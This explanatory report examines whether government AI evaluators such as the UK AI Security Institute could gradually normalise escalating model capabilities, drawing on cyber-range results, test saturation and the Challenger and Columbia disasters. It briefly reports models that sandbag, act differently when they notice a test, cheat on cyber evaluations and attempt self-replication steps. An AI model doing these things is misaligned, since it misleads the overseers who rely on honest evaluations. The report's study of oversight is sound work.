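# Whether a Stable Government Evaluator Can Itself Drift Toward Accepting Escalating AI Behavior

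## What does a government AI evaluator do, and what would count as drift?

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests AI models and reports on what they can do and how well their safety measures hold. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organizations in ten countries besides Britain. Governments have these bodies because the companies that build AI models also test them, and those companies have products to sell. Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on those companies to assess the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

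A body that has tested leading models since 2023 is well placed to notice slow changes in how AI systems behave, but it may also get used to them. Drift means that an evaluator gradually loosens its standards for what to measure, treat as alarming, report or recommend, without new evidence that justifies doing so.

### How the testing works

Evaluators concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the declaration governments signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, which uses the term for models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones of the time. The frontier therefore moves, and a model that was on it in 2023 is far behind it now.

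An evaluation is a structured test of such a model. The fullest public account of how a government runs one is *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute posted in October 2024. In some of the institute's tests, which are automated, the model answers a set of questions and a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by human experts. In others, the model gets software tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system. Specialists also probe models by hand, a practice called red teaming. Uplift studies are the slowest method. In these, people attempt a task with and without the model's help, and researchers compare the results. The institute planned to start with automated tests that take a few days and move on to expert work that can take several weeks if the results were concerning or surprising.

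A raw score means little without a baseline to compare it with. The institute uses either people (experts or novices, depending on the danger in question) or other leading models. Scores also depend on elicitation, the work testers do to get a model to show its full ability. They can write better prompts, train the model further on the task, connect it to tools or remove its safeguards. In 2024 the institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker would. In mid-2026 researchers at the AI Security Institute showed that raising the cap on computing power in a test changes how able a model looks and how fast the whole frontier seems to advance. One evaluator can therefore get different results from the same model, and a cheaper test with a lower cap will often make the model look less dangerous.

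A threshold is a result, set in advance, that is supposed to trigger concern or action. For instance, an evaluator might decide that if a model completes a certain simulated cyberattack in more than half of its attempts, its developer should strengthen the safeguards before release. Setting the threshold early keeps people from arguing about it with a particular model and launch date in mind.

### The UK institute and the US center

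The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that developers let it test leading models before release. Its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

The institute has almost no legal powers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding paper, states that the institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions. Ministers wanted an early warning system. The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so its access depends on goodwill. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*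 (2026), published on 18 November, members of Parliament warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the public and company assessments differ.

This may change. In October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would have to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The committee's report a month later still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

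When the institute finds something worrying, it can tell the developer, publish its findings, or go to ministers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. On 29 November 2026, its directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that they believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) gives the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham responded with four principles for an international discussion, including independent checks on developers. The letter placed no obligation on any company. A few weeks earlier, the government had appealed to developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*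 (2026): "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

The US center is smaller and has been less stable. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and had $10 million and around a dozen staff in 2024. According to NIST's news list, it was re-established in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its newest draft guidance uses "SI" where earlier documents used "AI". The center tests American models and Chinese models that anyone can download, and it has run joint tests with the UK institute. Araujo and colleagues classed both bodies as technical institutions without regulatory powers, so the US center, too, was built to inform and advise.

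The US center's leadership has been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026 after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials. By November the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is therefore doubtful that the US center can be called "stable", though the word is fair for the UK institute. If American standards have moved, a change of political direction is at least as likely to be the cause as slow habituation.

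### What "accepting" a behavior can mean

The AI Security Institute has no pass mark for models. In its October 2024 post, it judged the science "too nascent" for certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. Drift therefore cannot consist of lowering a pass mark. If an evaluator like this comes to accept a behavior, it must do so elsewhere in its work, and there are four places to look.

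Drift can happen in measurement. An evaluator may drop a test, or keep it but put less into it. Suppose it gives each model the same computing budget in 2026 as in 2024, while attackers now spend many times more. Every score is correct for that budget, but the scores become a worse measure of the actual danger each year. The UK institute has warned of this problem, cautioning in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An evaluator may therefore test less because of cost, even if no one there has decided that a risk matters less.

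An evaluator can also drift by keeping the same test but becoming less alarmed by the results. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of the UK institute's simulated network attacks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that it succeeded in six of ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a corporate network and three of ten at an attack on an industrial control system. By the time a tenth model does this, an evaluator might treat the result as routine. That may be right if defenses have improved in the meantime, but otherwise the evaluator is reacting less to the same danger. The 2024 testing plan leaves some room for this, since it reserves heavier testing for models that seem to improve on the previous state of the art in a relevant way. A model that only matches an alarming predecessor need not qualify,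 unless someone still finds the result concerning.

Reporting can soften while the testers' private view stays the same. The UK institute's recent language has been plain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its judgment that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Reporting would have drifted if a later evaluator, with the same evidence, wrote that safety methods "continue to mature". That phrase would not be false, but a minister who read it would see no need to act.

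The evaluator's last step is to make a recommendation. If it finds a weak safeguard, it might advise the developer to delay release until the safeguard is fixed. Two years later, it might find the same weakness in another model and advise the developer to watch for misuse after release. Evaluators that cannot order a delay influence developers mostly through advice, which they can give in private.

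These four can weaken separately. An evaluator could run more tests than ever, with better elicitation, and still have lost the ability to judge which results are bad, so more testing is weak evidence against drift. Losses in measurement do the most damage, because a behavior that nobody measures produces no result to be alarmed about, report or act on.

### Telling drift from recalibration

Standards should change when knowledge does. A change counts as recalibration if the evaluator announces it and argues for it openly, new evidence justifies it, and the evaluator would have agreed to the new standard if someone had described it before the models in question arrived.

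An easy case shows how the checks work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models had since substantially exceeded both trends. The institute announced the change and gave its evidence. It had revised an estimate rather than a standard, and the new estimate was more concerning, so the change gives no reason to suspect complacency.

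Cases where the standard loosens are harder to judge. Suppose models score very well on a set of biology questions, the evaluator treats this as alarming, and an uplift study then finds that the models barely help novices in practice. Lowering the alarm would be legitimate, because the UK institute had ranked these two kinds of evidence before the result came in. It wrote in 2024 that nobody should draw strong claims from automated tests alone, and that studies with human participants help to establish what level of ability is a concern.

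An evaluator might instead relax its standards because every leading model now has the ability and a year has passed without a disaster. Even if it announced the change openly and cited that year as new evidence, the change would fail the last check, because an evaluator asked in 2024 would surely have said that a dangerous ability doesn't become less dangerous by becoming common.

"Beforehand" also needs a fixed date. If an evaluator only ever asks whether it would have accepted this year's standard last year, it can approve ten small changes in turn that it would have rejected as a single change. The UK institute partly addresses this through what it calls preregistration. Before it receives a model, its staff write down and approve the methods, baselines, scoring and kind of headline statements they expect to make. This makes it harder to adjust an evaluation to fit its result, but it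 does not require the plan for a model in 2026 to be consistent with the plan for a model in 2024.

### The thresholds that have not appeared

Published thresholds would do that. In 2024 the institute described a comprehensive set of clearly defined risk and capability thresholds as part of a "gold standard" for decisions about frontier AI. It said it had begun work to identify capability thresholds and aimed eventually to define in advance which test results would count as crossing them. It also called for a shared framework for what a developer should have to do when a threshold is crossed.

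Two years on, the institute appears not to have published them. The best evidence is the November 2026 report of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which identifies ten gaps and lists the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds first. That finding concerns Britain's whole framework, and the committee says the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide what risk is acceptable. The institute may well have working thresholds that it keeps private, perhaps for good security reasons, but outsiders can't check them.

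The lack of a written threshold matters because anyone who kept the old version of one could see if the evaluator later edited or ignored it. Without one, the standard exists only as the judgment of the people who read the results. If an evaluator calls a finding "concerning" one year and omits the word after a similar finding two years later, the later finding may have been milder in a way the report doesn't mention, the staff may have learned something that justified a calmer view, or they may have got used to such findings. The published text would be the same in each case, and nothing in it would contradict the earlier report. Even the staff may not know which explanation is right.

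The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. Readers can use a series of published results like this to see whether scores rose and whether a test disappeared, but not to learn how high a score would have had to be for the institute to advise against a release.

The case for trusting a long-lasting government evaluator is that it keeps its old tests and results and has no product to sell. It can run a 2024 test on a 2026 model. The public forgets what alarmed it two years ago, and companies have reasons to forget. An institution with records can compare old and new results and report them to the Prime Minister, as the UK institute did in November.

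The case against relying on a stable evaluator to prevent drift is that its records preserve the numbers but not how alarming they seemed at the time. The staff of a long-lived evaluator see every step, each only slightly beyond the last, and they work closely with companies that could stop cooperating. There is no published threshold for when they, or anyone else, should object. On this view, stability makes the problem worse, because a respected institution that has slowly grown used to something will keep reassuring everyone else.

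## Can testing one model after another keep the baseline fixed?

Someone who tries a new AI model usually compares it with the last one they used, so most changes look small. The argument for continuity is that a lasting evaluator can compare models over a longer period. One body tests every leading model, so differences between laboratories' methods don't obscure the results. Because it keeps its old tasks and results, staff who join in 2026 can check what their predecessors saw in 2023, and because it has nothing to sell, it has no reason to choose a comparison that favors a new release. Its records also last longer than a release cycle, which matters more as the cycles get shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If all of this holds, people who have got used to each small change can still see on a chart how much the results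 have risen overall.

Stored results have uses beyond drawing that line. The AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test so that it seems less able than it is. The monitor flagged no model that reasoned openly about sandbagging, though a few models noticed the test and acted differently. The institute could not have run this check if it had kept only the percentages.

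### What two years of testing produced

In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on tests of more than 30 systems. In the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government described it as a summary designed to "cut through hype and misinformation". These are some of the changes that the AI Security Institute measured:

| What the institute tested | Early result | Later result |
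|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with one to three years' experience | under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% success (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified steps toward a model copying itself to other computers | under 5% success (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Length of cyber task a model can complete alone | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour (mid-2025) |

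Some of the comparisons were reassuring. The institute's specialists needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to defeat those of another model released six months later. They still got around the safeguards of every system they tested.

New models can't change the institute's human baselines. People with biology PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38% on its open-ended biology questions. Models first beat that score in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best exceeded it by up to 60%.

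Outsiders cannot verify much of this because the AI Security Institute published combined results without naming the models, and its charts generally show only the best score so far. The institute also warned that it may have underestimated what models can do, because it often could not train them further on a task and did not give them as much computing power as possible. For some models released before 2025, it tested a later version but plotted the original release date, which makes the early models look better than they were and later progress look slower.

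The series also shows how quickly models are improving at cyber tasks. The institute rates each task by how long an expert would need to complete it, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, the institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time for this length from 8 months to 4.7, which raised the implied growth from a factor of about 2.8 a year to 5.9.

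That is a large revision in three months, and the AI Security Institute checked how much the new figure depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Software tests by METR, a research nonprofit that uses the same kind of measure, implied 4.2 months. The task times are less certain, because the institute has timed real experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. The February figure also covers only the period since late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared, while the chart in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of period.

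In the same series, the institute also measures how many months it takes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to match one that its developer keeps private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for two recent ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

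To compare these models with older ones, AISI used 70 of the 96 tasks in its current set. It then tried all 96 with twenty times the computing budget, and each open model still matched the same private ones. This is good evidence that the choice of older tasks did not produce the result. But a lag is a relative measure, so it could stay at six months for years while downloadable models became many times more capable.

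### How models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so near the top that their results no longer show which is better. The AI Security Institute's set of short cyber tasks had almost reached that point by May 2026. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them. The institute had to limit how much computing each model could use, because without the limit models succeeded too often for it to calculate a task length for them.

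Other testers have the same trouble. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI reported that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. METR (2026) says more generally that many benchmarks based on human ability stop being useful once models get very good. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) described models as learning to hack faster than people could build tests for them.

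Evaluators usually respond by building a harder test. For cyber attacks, the UK institute builds ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack on its own through a long chain of steps. At the time of the Trends Report, models were getting better at the easiest of the first three stages of one nine-stage range but rarely completed the next two. Another range, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

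Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones in April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Within weeks, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed both of the institute's ranges. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had left a route in for the model to find.

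The institute then built Zero Energy, a simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, explains that the range has no intentional way in, so a model has to find one. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months, and the institute intended the range to stay difficult for some time.

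AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the test measured the models' ability, not what an ordinary user could get them to do. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the institute's Henry de Zoete wrote, "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

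The rise from 3 of 10 in April to 12 of 12 in December, on a harder network, is clearly a large advance, but nobody can say how large. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute cannot put a precise number on how much harder Zero Energy is than the earlier ranges. The institute has not yet run other companies' models on the new range, so Mythos Preview has no score there. A pass doesn't always mean the same thing either, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

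Correcting a flawed test can also make results harder to compare over time. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to Zero Energy's internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold. According to Thesis9, the next version will test starts from outside and inside the network separately. That is a better test, but the December results will be hard to compare with it, particularly with the runs that start from outside.

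A saturated range still has some use, because an evaluator can keep measuring how quickly and cheaply models solve it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had identical success rates, but GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That difference would matter a good deal to an attacker. If the institute keeps running Zero Energy on new models, it can track such differences for as long as costs keep falling.

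### Why an unchanged test can still mislead

An evaluator might try to avoid these breaks by keeping the test and its conditions the same. The UK institute did this with its short cyber tasks, limiting every model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task so that it could compare models from different dates.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, raised the limit to 50 million tokens to find out how much the old limit had reduced measured capability. The length of task that the best models could complete rose from about 2 hours to about 14, and the trend over the previous year became roughly 60% steeper. If task length had been doubling every 4.7 months under the old limit, it would double about every 2.9 months on the steeper trend.

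Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. A task that takes a person an hour takes a model millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model may fail them only because it ran out of tokens. No model the institute tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens. In March 2026, the institute and the security company Irregular had already published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which similarly found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

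AISI found that newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so tests with a fixed token limit underestimate each new generation's ability by a larger amount. Comparisons between models would still hold if the underestimate were constant, but because it grows, a government that watched only the scores under the old limit would underestimate how fast models were improving.

More computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack, but on HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute now tests leading models at several computing budgets and reports how the scores rise. This keeps the old comparison and adds a more realistic one, though the institute has to pay for the larger runs.

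Elicitation also affects whether results are comparable across the series. In one experiment for the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the software that lets a model use tools and plan its work. The same model then scored nearly 10 percentage points higher on the same kind of cyber tasks, within the same token limit. Later models therefore need similar elicitation effort to keep the series consistent, and an evaluator with more models to test each year may struggle to give each one that much work.

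Time limits work much like token limits. Constantin reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. Four days allow many parallel runs but only two consecutive runs of the length that GPT-6 Astra typically needed, which leaves little time to study a surprising result and try again. The institute acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The institute may have wanted only four days for this range. But if companies allowed less time for each new model, evaluators would underestimate later models more than earlier ones.

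### Linking an old test to a new one

When a test is no longer useful, an evaluator can link it to its replacement through models that took both. Suppose that, on the old test, model P can complete tasks of up to 2 hours and model Q tasks of up to 4 hours. On the new test, which has messier tasks, they manage only 1 hour and 2 hours. The evaluator concludes that an hour on the new test corresponds to two on the old one. A later model, R, reaches 10 hours on the new test, which is about 20 hours on the old scale, even if the old test had no task that long.

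This conversion is an estimate because it depends on a few models, a limited number of attempts and the particular tasks in each test. The choice of tasks can matter a lot. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, even though their average score is higher.

Let s be the typical error in one link, measured in doublings, so that an error of one doubling makes a model look twice or half as capable as it is. If the errors in successive links are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they will partly cancel. The variance, which is the square of the typical error, grows by s² with each link. After n links, the typical total error is therefore s√n.

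If every link is wrong in the same direction by an amount b, the errors don't cancel, and the total error after n links is n times b.

There is good reason to expect this second pattern. Evaluators replace a test when models can complete nearly all of it, so the models that take both tests tend to be near the top of the old one. For example, a model might be able to handle 16-hour tasks when the longest task in the old test takes 12 hours, so the evaluator records 12 hours. The same model then scores 8 hours on the new test. An hour on the new test is equivalent to two on the old one, but the evaluator calculates one and a half. On the old scale, every later model will then look a quarter less capable than it is, an error of about 0.4 doublings. If models also reach the limit of the new test before anyone replaces it, the next change of test will add a similar error in the same direction.

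The table compares the two kinds of error when both s and b are 0.4 doublings.

| Number of links | Independent errors | Constant bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 doublings (a factor of 1.3) | 0.4 doublings (a factor of 1.3) |
| 4 | 0.8 doublings (a factor of 1.7) | 1.6 doublings (a factor of 3) |
| 9 | 1.2 doublings (a factor of 2.3) | 3.6 doublings (a factor of 12) |

After nine links with the constant bias, a model that can complete 120-hour tasks would appear on the original scale to be capable of only 10-hour tasks. Each link would have looked reasonable to the people who made it, and the errors would all make later models seem less capable than they are. Running more models through both tests reduces the independent errors, but it doesn't reduce the bias if all of those models are near the old test's ceiling.

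The evaluator has to introduce the new test earlier, while some models still get middling scores on both. The 70 tasks that the UK institute kept for historical comparison provide the kind of overlap this requires. Zero Energy is much less useful for this purpose, because one model failed every attempt and the other two passed every completed one. Such results rank the models but don't show how far apart they are.

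Open-weight models would make good links between tests. As AISI points out, their providers can't change or withdraw them after release, so an evaluator could run the same model in 2026 and 2028. Each model could link only a few generations of tests, though. A model with middling scores on the 2024 tests would probably score zero on Zero Energy, so it could not link the two directly.

### Who decides how much is too much

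A lasting evaluator can keep a sound record with enough overlap, money and time, and the British record has already been useful. Anyone who doubts that models have become better at cyber attacks can use it to compare results from 2023 and 2026. The institute can also use it to catch its own mistakes. According to Thesis9, the institute has repeatedly revised its forecasts upward this year. De Zoete's surprise at the Zero Energy result is some evidence against habituation, since people used to such leaps would have had less reason to remark on one.

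The record does not show how much escalation is acceptable. In April, a model that could sometimes break into a weakly defended network prompted international warnings. By December, two models could reliably break into a better-defended network, which is clearly more serious.

The public standard for that result came from OpenAI, which rates its models under its own Preparedness Framework. The company had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level. The institute said that its findings supported the rating. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The AI Security Institute follows this practice more generally, writing in its Trends Report that it assesses models against the companies' own risk thresholds.

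If OpenAI loosened its definition of "Critical" next year, the institute could use its stored results to show that an earlier model had met the old, stricter definition. But the institute has not published a threshold of its own for judging whether the new definition was too lenient.

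## How can a standard slip without anyone deciding to lower it?

An evaluator without a published threshold still has to compare each new model with something, and the previous model is the easiest choice. The evaluator may then accept a large change in small steps.

NASA did much the same with the space shuttle. It kept launching with a known fault until January 1986, when the fault destroyed Challenger and killed its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the case for a decade and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996, called what she found the normalization of deviance. An organization departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions its members regard the departure as normal. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that insiders can come to accept behavior that outsiders would see as plainly deviant.

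Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, says she concluded that managers under pressure to launch had followed the rules, though many people had assumed they knowingly broke them. So an evaluator can't rule out drift by showing that its staff followed procedure.

### The damage to the O-rings

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments. At each joint between segments, two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, kept hot gas from escaping, and similar rings sealed the nozzle. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original standard therefore allowed no damage to the rings.

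A test in 1977 had shown that the joints between segments opened slightly under pressure, when they should have closed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected, and one of their memos called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable", but the design stayed. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once a joint had opened, and reclassified the seal as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

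Meanwhile, the rings had started to burn. These are the main steps in the commission's record:

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Did not raise it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and cited a test in which a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed |
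| January 1985 | Gas got past primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition undesirable "but acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; its backup lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 calculation changed the standard from no damage to damage of up to 0.090 inches. The margin was only about 5%, but engineers could now describe the next burned ring as consistent with their prediction.

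The nozzle ring of April 1985 eroded by almost twice the supposed maximum. Thiokol blamed the leak check, in which technicians blew air into the joint before launch. NASA raised the air pressure to make the check more reliable, but the air also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the pressure in two steps, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Officials from both organizations later testified that they had known about the holes.

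The 1981 erosion remained the deepest found in any joint between segments. An engineer who tracked only the depth of damage in those joints would have seen no trend, although damage was becoming more frequent and gas had begun to get past the primary rings. An evaluator that follows a single score could miss an escalation in the same way.

### Anomaly, analysis, acceptance, new baseline

After each bad flight, NASA engineers analyzed the anomaly, managers formally accepted the risk, and the damage became part of the baseline for judging the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, testified that a launch constraint obliged him to check whether new damage was "within our experience base". Every accepted flight enlarged that base, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, compares to an elastic waistband.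 A damaged ring could pass a review in 1985 that it would have failed in 1981, without anyone having to rewrite the review's rules.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which NASA lowered its standards because it had got away with the last flight. Vaughan disagreed. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her view that engineering analysis and successful missions had convinced the people involved that it was safe to fly. If she is right, NASA's managers didn't think they were gambling, so hiring people who would never gamble with lives is not enough to keep a standard from slipping.

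Her account fits the official decisions, which treated the damage as normal, better than it fits the private views of some of the people who knew most about the damage. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could mean "loss of human life". His colleague Robert Ebeling thought that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seal.

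A reasonable objection to this idea is that engineers learn by accepting some anomalies after studying them. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and engineers expected many anomalies on every mission. If NASA had stopped for each one, the shuttle would never have flown. The same is true of AI testing, where many odd results turn out to be harmless.

One way to tell the difference is to see what happens when a prediction fails. The 1984 analysis was a form of learning because it made a claim that later flights could contradict, and a flight in 1985 did. The astronaut Sally Ride, another commissioner, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle, it should also be suspect for the joints between segments. Mulloy replied that the old, weaker leak check had probably missed a faulty ring, and that the joints between segments already got the stronger check. That was a plausible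 hypothesis, but NASA kept flying while it was still investigating.

The shuttle program's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were also weak evidence that the risk was low. If each flight had carried a 12% risk of disaster, which no one would knowingly have accepted, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about one in twenty.

By the end of 1985, Marshall wanted to clear problems that had been open for more than six months, and Thiokol asked to close this one while its engineers were still looking for a fix. Asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell told the commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

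### The night before the launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, 34 people at Thiokol, Marshall and the launch site held a teleconference. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, because cold rubber is stiffer and might not seal in time.

Even the engineers trying to stop the launch took their temperature limit from the coldest launch the shuttle had survived, in January 1985, when gas had got past the primary O-rings in two joints between segments.

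George Hardy, a senior Marshall official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy repeated the reasoning that had justified earlier flights. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when the others asked him to.

Thiokol's staff then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation. Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," whereas earlier reviews had required Thiokol to prove that it was.

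That night the participants looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that joints between segments had suffered heat damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. The records already on file were complete enough to show the danger, but nobody had analyzed them this way. The Rogers Commission noted with surprise that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the discussion.

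If an evaluator has accepted a behavior in several models, a tester who finds it alarming in the next one may have to prove that all the earlier judgments were wrong.

### Why NASA did it again

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, set up a safety office at its headquarters and flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts.

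The original specification said that the space shuttle's external tank must not shed debris. Yet debris damage on the first flight, in 1981, forced NASA to replace more than 300 heat-protection tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. Managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights.

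Some of the largest pieces came from one fitting on the tank, which lost foam on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures. Until 2002, NASA had listed each such loss that it noticed as an "in-flight anomaly", which staff had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. After a large piece came off that October, managers gave the problem a lower status and let the deadline for explaining it slip past the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

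NASA's safety office had estimated a 99% chance that the fitting would not lose foam on the next flight. It based this on the previous 61 flights. Someone chose that starting point, which excluded three earlier losses NASA knew about. The office also counted a matching fitting on the other side of the tank, which no picture had ever shown losing foam.

The agency had also forgotten a near miss. In 1988, debris knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis, and a thick metal plate that happened to lie underneath may have been all that prevented a burn-through. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera. Fourteen years later, managers who learned of the strike on Columbia declined to request pictures.

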